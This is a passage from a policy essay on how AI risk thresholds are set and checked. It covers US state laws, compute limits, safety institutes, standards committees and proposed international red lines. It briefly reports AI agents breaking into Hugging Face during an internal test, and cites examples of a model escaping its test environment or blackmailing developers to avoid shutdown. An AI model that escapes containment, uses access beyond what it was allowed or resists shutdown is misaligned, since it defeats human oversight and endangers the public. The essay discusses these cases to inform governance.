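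A regulator needs enough knowledge to see when a company's evidence is weak, and American states still need to build more of it. According to a comparison by KPMG, the accounting firm, reports of serious incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the financial regulator in New York. Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of its whole law. None of these agencies began as an AI regulator, but they can hire people with the knowledge they need, and one person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since moved to the California office. Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so taxpayers need not cover the whole budget.

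Industry influence is a more serious problem for the legitimacy argument. If companies can shape the law to suit themselves, a limit set by a legislature may in effect be one the companies chose. California's act offers some evidence of this. The state's Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists what legislators changed "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers.

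All three changes made the law weaker or narrower, though some of those objections may have been sound, and lawmakers ordinarily listen to the companies that must obey a law. Illinois's governor has accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Experts also move between policy work and AI companies. For example, one of the three leaders of the expert group whose recommendations shaped California's act now works at Anthropic.

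The reply is that companies have even more influence when they set their own thresholds, because they can write limits that suit them without lobbying anyone. Lobbying a legislature at least leaves a record, and in this case a committee published a list of the concessions. Other legislatures can also decide differently, as Illinois did when it enacted an audit requirement nine months after California passed its law without one.

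That second protection may not last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint for federal law that a frontier developer published in June 2026. The blueprint would write the three states' laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but the laws it would copy leave the thresholds to developers, and no state could then try a stricter arrangement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. California's act already gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

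Borders limit any national or state law. A model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, and Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold for AI may have to count harm anywhere in the world. This weakens the legitimacy argument, because the Kenyan patients cannot vote in California. A legislature can claim to represent far more of the affected people than a company's board can, but not all of them.

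Unlike a company's promise, a legal limit binds every developer in the jurisdiction, so none of them loses ground to a domestic rival by complying. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause because careful companies would fall behind careless ones. A legal limit does not solve that problem when the rival is outside the jurisdiction.

### How the compute limits have aged

The remaining objection is that statutes change too slowly for AI. The training-compute limits are a fair test of this because they are the main technical numbers that legislators have written into these laws.

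The American figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from the October 2023 executive order. California adopted it in September 2025, after the federal government had rescinded the order. Illinois followed in July 2026, about 2.7 years after the order was issued, with a limit that, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, mirrors the order's.

Progress in training methods pushes such a limit out of date in one direction. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would then need, by July 2026, only

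$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{2.7}} \approx 5 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a twentieth of the American limit and half the European one. A developer could build a model as capable as those that worried the drafters in 2023 and stay below both limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that California's limit would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found those models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

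Growth in computing power has the opposite effect. If developers also triple their computing power each year, a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would reach 10²⁶ by mid-2026, even if it had stayed well behind the leaders. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the law could cover many more developers for this reason. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from the strictest duties, but it would do so even for one with a dangerous model. A fixed threshold can therefore miss risky models while covering ordinary ones.

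New York's original act offered a partial remedy by also covering distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model and which can inherit some of its abilities at much lower cost. The March 2026 amendments removed that provision to match California's law.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) foresaw much of this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They call thresholds of this kind imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to provide a way to replace the measure itself as well as update its value. California has partly done this. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. The power that legislators removed from the bill would have let the attorney general make some of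 these changes directly.

The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour compute over measures that track danger more closely. The EU's criteria for identifying models with systemic risk go beyond compute to include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and whether at least 10,000 businesses will have access. A regulator can use these to cover a model that falls below the compute threshold.

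The objection is right about compute limits, which began to go out of date within a few years. This is a modest problem, because in these laws the compute number determines only which developers have duties, not how much risk is tolerable. Limits that refer directly to harm have lasted far longer. The American aviation figure of one in a billion appears in a 1988 circular, and aircraft have changed a great deal since then. Better technology may make such a limit easier to meet, but it does not change what the limit means. The states' figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries should last in the same way, once a legislature or regulator decides what probability to attach to it.

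## The case for national AI safety institutes and standards bodies

A legal limit on harm can last for decades, but legislatures are badly placed to work out which test results would breach it, or to revise the answer as models improve. Supporters of AI safety institutes and standards bodies would have the legislature state the aim and an expert body turn it into a measurable limit, which that body could update without a new law.

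Suppose that a law forbade the release of any model expected to add more than 0.01 successful biological attacks per year, or one per century. In the formula given earlier, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts, $N$, times the probability that each one succeeds, $P$. If a model changes only $P$, the largest increase the law allows is

$$\Delta P_{\max} = \frac{0.01}{N}$$

If an expert body estimated that there would be 20 serious attempts a year, it would let a model raise each attempt's chance of success by up to 0.05 percentage points. It would then look for the capabilities that could raise the chance that far, and for the test results that would reveal them. If new intelligence pointed to 40 attempts, the allowance would fall to 0.025 points, and the body would tighten the capability threshold without a change in the law.

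In practice, the split between the legislature's role and the experts' would be less clear. If the evidence were consistent with anywhere from 10 to 100 attempts, the strictest allowance would be a tenth of the loosest, and choosing one would mean deciding how cautious to be. Unless the legislature gave instructions on this, the experts would partly decide the tolerable level themselves.

A common limit would also make companies easier to compare. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers*, developers' use of different tiers has left room for experiment but makes it hard to see the overall risk or tell whose precautions work best. The Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the foundations for a shared set of tiers.

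### What the institutes may do now

*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) summarises a workshop on AI safety institutes held by the same Initiative. Participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties. The memo also discusses how institutes might work with regulators, handle classified material and contribute to the international scientific report on AI safety. An institute could do all of this, and most of the work needed to set a threshold, without the authority to impose one.

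*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote before its change of name in February 2025, describes how the institute would build a threshold. It would start with a model of the routes to harm, identify capabilities that would remove a barrier now stopping attackers, assign a set of tests to each capability, and decide in advance which results would cross the threshold. That last step would have answered the complaint about OpenAI's Astra announcement, which did not include the scores the model had to reach. The institute also noted that detailed risk models often need highly sensitive information about attackers, which favours a government body.

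At that time the institute had only begun to identify thresholds, and it cannot make them binding. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of examining and testing new types of AI and researching safety. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful models, but Rough's (2026) briefing for members of Parliament, *AI safety*, reports that the government has not introduced such a law. Ministers gained powers in 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by October.

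*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in the British arrangements. The first it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. A month earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Cabinet Office published this message in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), alongside plans to explore stronger legal protections. Used as a threshold, the message has the same fault as the companies' own phrases, because it leaves the developer to decide what "adequately" means.

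The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The government's AI Action Plan tasks it with developing evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, according to a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on standards for testing before release, but it cannot set a binding threshold either.

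In June 2026, President Trump gave an intelligence agency the decision on a threshold for cyber capabilities. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The NSA's director determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", while NIST's director is only consulted, through the Secretary of Commerce.

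This is an updatable capability threshold set by a technical agency, broadly in line with the theory, but it is not an intolerable risk threshold, because a developer whose model crosses it can decline to take part and release the model anyway. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

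The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that developers cannot examine what the agency is testing or confirm that it treats every company alike, and that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models against it. It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them, but an agency could still publish a description of the capability it considers dangerous. Companies could then plan for the limit, and the public could dispute it.

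Congress may yet put the civilian centre into law. A House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to do so, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed principles for federal regulation that include a government role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

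### Access, powers and changes of government

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may lack the evidence to set a good threshold, because a company has most reason to refuse access to a model when it expects an unwelcome result. Cooperation has worked reasonably well so far, and the British institute was testing the latest generation of models in October 2026. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

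One remedy is to turn the institute into a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants the British institute to have authority to oversee frontier developers and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* instead recommends leaving regulation to others and making the British institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. It would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards and support outside assessments.

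Engineers may speak less freely to people who can fine their employer, which is a good reason to keep inspection separate from enforcement. Parliament could still require developers to open their models to the institute, with another body holding the power to penalise them. The EU combines the two roles in its AI Office. Ziosi and colleagues count a unit of that office among the bodies that resemble safety institutes, and the office also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

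Institutes also depend on the government in power. The Biden administration created the American one in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" and emphasizing innovation and national security more. When Britain renamed its institute, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If an institute develops a threshold for a social harm under one government, the next government might drop it.

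Arm's-length status or a founding statute would give an institute some protection from political control. Full protection would be undesirable, because voters ought to be able to change which harms the state treats as intolerable and how much risk it accepts. They have much less reason to want a minister deciding whether a particular model passed a test. A statute could leave the choice of harms and tolerable risk levels to ministers and Parliament, but forbid ministers to interfere with individual test results. This would fit the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's view that the government should decide how much risk is acceptable, informed by research and accountable to Parliament.

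Some academics and civil society groups doubt that technical bodies will choose the right things to measure. At the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants worried that evaluations might focus on "hitting arbitrary thresholds" for a model and neglect the developer's safety practices throughout the model's life. The British method of deriving each threshold from a route to harm addresses the concern about arbitrary thresholds well, but does less to address the neglect of safety practices. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a threshold applied only at release would have come too late.

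### How a committee writes a standard

A technical standard is a document that sets out terms, methods or requirements agreed by specialists. The main international standards on AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution and the American National Standards Institute. These bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and many of those experts work for companies.

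A member usually proposes a project, and the committee votes on whether to begin. A working group then writes a draft, the national bodies send comments, and the group revises it until there is broad agreement. An international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

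The two best-known documents on AI risk do not set a limit on it. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. It adds guidance on AI-specific risks to the usual process of setting criteria and comparing the evidence with them. The organisation chooses the criteria itself, based on how much and what kind of risk it may take to pursue its objectives.

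NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance and does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST defines this tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and notes that laws, industry norms and public policy can influence it. The framework does contain something like a red line, which is that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. But NIST attaches no probability or test result to this advice, so the organisation must judge when the risk is present and when it is under control.

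A developer could follow either document carefully and still adopt a very lax threshold. This flexibility is reasonable in guidance for every kind of organisation, because a shop using a chatbot and a laboratory training a frontier model cannot use the same threshold. But it means existing standards let companies decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable.

### Legal effect in the European Union

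A standard can have legal effect in the EU without being compulsory. The European Commission asks a recognised organisation, such as the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following this "harmonised standard" meets the legal duties it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show that it meets those duties in another way.

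The AI Act extends this arrangement to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and lets their providers rely on the Code of Practice until a suitable standard exists. If a future standard specified which safeguards were needed for which biological test results, most providers would probably follow it to avoid defending a method of their own. The thresholds chosen by the standards committee would then work much like legal ones. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private organisations write them.

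That makes the membership of the committees important. Employers usually pay for their experts' time, so a large company can afford to send people to years of meetings more easily than a university or a patients' group can. Companies have evidence that the committee needs, national bodies cast the final votes, and the EU subsidises some consumer and environmental organisations to take part. These are good reasons to let industry help decide how to run a test, but they do not give a committee a mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. Companies have no special knowledge of that question and have a financial interest in a lenient answer.

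The Commission could deal with this by writing the tolerable level into its request and asking the committee only for a way to measure it. But the method might not be ready in time. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules. Frontier models change faster than those uses. Anthropic went through nine versions of its safety policy in less than the three years ISO takes to develop a typical standard.

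The Act allows the Commission, in some circumstances, to adopt its own "common specifications" when the standards organisations fail to deliver. Institutes might also write the first versions of standards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests they could work faster than traditional standards organisations while keeping quality high. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that someone must first work out which standards are missing and match them to public policy aims, and suggests the institutes might have a role in this.

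Formal committees would then be most useful for matters that change slowly, such as whether a developer should compare the average result of an uplift study or the upper end of its range with a threshold. A rule on this could stay in force for years while the tests changed every few months.

### A taskforce for evaluation standards

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster body inside the institutions that the AI Act created. Its vetted researchers would maintain standards for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) and update them, for example, every twelve months or whenever the EU's scientific advisers issued a formal alert about a possible systemic risk.

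Its standards would promote four qualities in a test:

- internal validity, so that a result reflects the model and not a flaw in the method;
- external validity, so that it tells people something about behaviour outside the test;
- reproducibility, so that the same procedure gives consistent results;
- portability, so that different organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

Current tests are often inadequate. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which ten runs of one science benchmark gave noticeably different scores. They also criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards through further training. A dangerous model could be judged acceptable under a threshold based on either kind of result.

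The taskforce would also help to keep a list of systemic risks up to date and describe experiments that would demonstrate the presence of each one. This comes close to setting capability thresholds, because these descriptions would give developers most of what they need to tell when they have reached one. The proposal does not make the taskforce responsible for deciding how much of the risk is tolerable, but the taskforce would vet outside evaluators and audit evaluations by those evaluators, developers and the AI Office.

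Whether industry experts could join the taskforce would depend on where the EU put it. If it sat within the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, its members would have to be independent of industry, though company experts could still give evidence. Industry experts could be members if it sat within the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the member states' AI board. CEN, which cooperates formally with ISO, has a permanent seat on the Forum, so the taskforce's work would have an easier route into international standards there.

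The Panel is the better host for the taskforce, whose work may influence when a company has to restrict a product. The taskforce can pass its work to CEN without having company employees as members. If those employees appeared to have written their own tests, it would find it hard to regain the public's trust. Independence would make the taskforce harder to staff, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers. Paskov and colleagues expect recruitment to be difficult if the taskforce cannot match industry salaries or hire people with industry ties, and they warn that conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus could slow it down.

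They also acknowledge that standards could do harm. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators when there are already too few, or stop existing ones from trying better methods. The public might also trust a developer too much because it had followed every procedure, especially since it would be hard to tell whether the standards were reducing risk at all.

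## The case for international panels and negotiated limits

An American agency or a European committee can set limits only for its own jurisdiction, but a model can cause harm anywhere. Supporters of international limits conclude that no single country or company should accept that risk on behalf of everyone else.

The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened this argument. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member expert group created by the United Nations (UN), announced its brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The experts warned that a local failure could spread across borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

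A government can impose too much risk on foreigners without being careless. Suppose that its country receives a share $b$ of a model's worldwide benefit, $B$, and bears a share $h$ of the expected harm, $H$, with both measured in the same unit. A government that considers only its own people will allow the release as long as $hH < bB$, or

$$H < \frac{b}{h}B$$

A country that gets half the benefit of a release and bears a twentieth of the harm would accept expected harm of up to ten times the benefit, even though the world as a whole would lose whenever expected harm exceeded the benefit. This gap between national and global interests is widest for pandemics and cyberattacks that spread, and narrower for accidents that mostly hurt people near the developer.

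Few countries host leading AI developers. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Many of these countries are less able to cope with misuse. After the Seoul summit, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for binding rules agreed by the whole world. In a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, she rejected leaving the matter to voluntary deals between companies and a few nations.

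Separate national limits may also undermine one another. Organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign, argue that without a treaty, companies could evade regulation by moving to the country with the laxest rules. Moving a frontier developer would be difficult, since the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A company can more easily threaten to withhold its product from a strict country, a tactic experts warned about at a meeting described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). A government may also relax its limits for fear of foreign competition, even if no company threatens to leave. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

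Supporters of international action make two separate proposals. One is for scientists to assess the evidence on behalf of all countries, and the other is for governments to negotiate prohibitions that apply to every developer.

### What the scientific panels may do

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a joint scientific assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which synthesises evidence on AI capabilities, risks and safety. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. A regulator could use the evidence to set a threshold, but the experts have no mandate to set one themselves.

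The UN General Assembly adopted the UN panel's more formal mandate without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to synthesise existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and allows it to add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The resolution does not mention thresholds or red lines. The panel may therefore provide evidence for a limit, but "non-prescriptive" rules out recommending that governments adopt one.

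The panel could still do much of the technical work. For example, it could assess how much a capability raises the chance of a biological attack, and which test results would reveal that capability. A government that had chosen a tolerable probability could then use the panel's findings to set a capability threshold. Climate scientists work under a similar restriction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared the effects of 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming, but governments chose the temperature goals in the Paris Agreement.

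The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want the UN panel to publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. This would fit the panel's mandate if the panel explained what a test could detect and left governments to decide what to prohibit. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened, which suggests it could produce this one fairly quickly.

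Before the UN created its panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended two separate processes. The UN would produce a broad assessment with deep involvement from its member states, while independent scientists would write a faster annual report on advanced AI. Governments that help write an assessment are more likely to accept its findings, but their involvement takes time.

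The UN chose a model closer to the scientists' report. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and their findings need no UN approval. This protects the findings from political bargaining but also makes them easier for governments to ignore.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay helped lead the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they write that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, and they want a formal channel for the panel's evidence before the next Dialogue in May.

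The Dialogue is a weak place to negotiate limits. The UN General Assembly created it as a forum for discussion. It meets for up to two days a year, and the co-chairs then write a summary. In 2027 the co-chairs must also consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas", which could include thresholds. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, so limits on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear command would have to come from elsewhere.

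The panel also depends on other people's tests. According to its preliminary report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An international panel can judge that evidence more impartially than a company would, but it cannot make up for results that a company withholds.

### Who would draw and check the red lines

Those who want governments to negotiate red lines, which apply whatever the safeguards, differ over what an international body should inspect.

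The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that countries write domestic rules that meet global standards. An international audit would determine whether a country's rules met those standards, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits national regulators and the regulators inspect the airlines.

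This proposal directly addresses the fear that companies will move to a country with lax rules, because a developer there could not sell its products abroad. It would do less about a model that a company used only internally or whose weights it published for free, because the company would not need foreign customers.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two civil society groups launched at the UN in September 2025, proposes that governments agree on red lines in a treaty. National regulators would then license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would examine AI systems directly to verify that those from any company or country complied. Direct inspection would give other countries more reason to trust the result but would require much more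 expertise and access to companies' models.

Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, both signed the Global Call. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, September 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. For nuclear weapons, the IAEA sends inspectors, while for infectious diseases, the World Health Organization relies heavily on governments to report outbreaks. The Global Call's organisers want checks on AI to be closer to the nuclear model.

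That month, AI executives publicly warned about the technology. Koh and Walton (2026) responded in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Because states make treaties, this route would give governments the main role in setting the thresholds. They could assign the checking to inspectors, national regulators or both.

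Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, would start with the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, he asked them to agree on what AI should never be permitted to do. He also plans to deal directly with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. A developer is likely to learn of either event first, so the countries would need an inspector with access to the developer's records, or at least a rule requiring developers to report such events.

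Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. Governments might accept this more readily than a prohibition, because it would leave room to release a dangerous model with strong safeguards.

### Turning broad appeals into rules

The Global Call has been criticised as vague. Gizmodo, in *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*, described the plan as finding extreme examples that everyone thinks are bad and agreeing on those. The organisers do not endorse specific red lines and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers report that six workshops in five countries identified the same six areas of danger, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities.

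This is weak evidence that governments are close to a deal. The campaign organised the workshops, so they probably attracted people who were already sympathetic. Governments can also agree that biological weapons belong on the list while accepting very different chances of an attack.

Some of the organisers' examples would be hard to apply, such as a ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Experts at the meeting that The Future Society describes pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI. Because this happens gradually, they expected any chosen limit to be contentious. Türk's example of an escape would also be hard to apply, because the outcome depends on the security of the test environment as well as the model's abilities. A fairly weak model might therefore escape when a much more dangerous one, tested in a better-built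 environment, does not.

The organisers also cite OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level for cybersecurity as a sign that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. But OpenAI released Astra once it judged the safeguards sufficient, so the rule worked as a capability threshold. A red line would have kept the model off the market. Not everyone who signed the Global Call would necessarily want that, and the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

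Vague limits are easier to defend as a first step. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in general terms and lists particular chemicals in an annex, which its members can amend more easily than the treaty itself. An AI treaty could state the outcome that governments refuse to accept and put the tests for compliance in an annex. But until those tests exist, each government could decide for itself whether its companies had complied.

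### Which countries would have to agree

The United States has objected even to the scientific panel. A US representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. She also complained that the selection of members was not transparent. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The complaint about authority does not really apply to a panel that cannot prescribe anything, but it would apply to an international inspectorate whose findings could keep an American model off the market.

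Rivalry with China is the main reason to doubt that the United States would accept such an inspectorate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is nonetheless the rational choice for both countries. A simple model shows when this could be true. Suppose that a country that races adds a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that would cost each country $C$. Racing brings a gain of $A$ if the rival holds back, and holding back while the rival races brings a loss of $L$. If the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back too as long as $pC > A$. If the rival races, it does better to race as long as $L > pC$. So when

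$$A < pC < L$$

each country will want to do whatever it expects the other to do.

Verification would help because a country that could see its rival holding back would have no reason to race. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties lack trust in each other.

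Inspection would not be enough if either government thought the danger was so small that $pC$ was below $A$, because it would then prefer to race even if its rival held back. A joint scientific assessment could help negotiations by giving both governments the same evidence about $p$. Each country has two members on the UN panel, the most the resolution allows. The two countries have already found some common ground. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they discussed the need for guardrails on AI.

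Other countries could conclude a treaty without the United States and China. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which smaller countries concluded although the largest military powers refused to join. An AI treaty of this kind would reach very few developers. The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models counted for 2025, so the treaty would have covered the other 13, about 12%.

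The remaining countries do have some influence over the chips that developers need. ASML, a European company, and TSMC, in East Asia, each supply at least 80% of the world market for one step in advanced chip production. The companies' home governments could make sales conditional on respecting the red lines, though they would risk retaliation. Türk's plan would give countries in the supply chain a part in setting the limits.

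A deal among hosts and suppliers would still leave out most of the people at risk. The UN panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund to help poorer countries take part in the Dialogue. A government without the experts or equipment to assess a model would gain less from a seat. But wider participation could also weaken the limits. Some of the experts who met in December 2025 feared that non-democratic governments would block agreement or make the red lines less strict. The best compromise may be for a small group to negotiate first, provided other countries can comment on the limits and join later.

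### Slow negotiations and sudden crises

The Global Call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. In September, Türk was still asking the Human Rights Council, "where is the action?"

Treaties on dangerous technologies have often taken much longer than the campaign allowed. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The delay would be particularly damaging for a treaty with a fixed compute limit, such as the one that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes after reviewing earlier plans. Suppose again that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After five years of negotiation, a developer would need only

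$$\frac{1}{3^5} = \frac{1}{243}$$

of the original computing power to train an equally capable model. A technical body would have to be able to update the figure without a new round of ratification.

Governments could also make progress without a new treaty. The experts at the December meeting broadly preferred to harmonise national rules step by step, using model laws and government purchasing. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several wanted courts to apply existing treaties to AI. These treaties already have wide support, but they govern the conduct of states. A court might struggle to decide how much help a company's model may give before the company's home country has broken the treaty. Harmonised national rules would take effect sooner than a new treaty, but each country could abandon them when competition intensified.

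Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too great to ignore. Events since its publication in March 2026 partly test this claim. After the Hugging Face break-in, several prominent lawyers, former leaders and UN officials called for international limits. World leaders at the UN General Assembly also urged restraint in the race to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but argued that the situation required practical solutions. The incident had drawn more attention to the subject but had not led to a binding limit.

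Chatham House may still be right, because the break-in did much less harm than the disasters these limits are meant to prevent. But waiting for something worse would be a poor strategy, since some of those disasters could be irreversible. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal analysis, also warns that even agreements reached after a severe crisis could fail, because the monitoring would be intrusive or because countries might not keep their promises to share the benefits of AI.

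Governments can work out tests and inspection methods before they agree on limits. The IDAIS scientists recommend having ways to test for red lines before there is a meaningful risk that a model will cross them. If a crisis later made governments willing to act, they could negotiate limits that inspectors already knew how to check.

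## Who should check whether a threshold has been crossed

Whoever checks whether a threshold has been crossed needs access to the model, the skill to test it, and enough independence from the developer to report an unwelcome result. The developer has the most access but is the least independent. Governments and third-party evaluators are more independent, but they can test only what they are given access to.

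### Self-assessment

The best argument for letting a developer check its own model is the access and speed described earlier. OpenAI acted on its own finding about Astra within a day, and an outside evaluator could easily have needed longer than that to negotiate a contract. Self-assessment also keeps confidential information inside the company.

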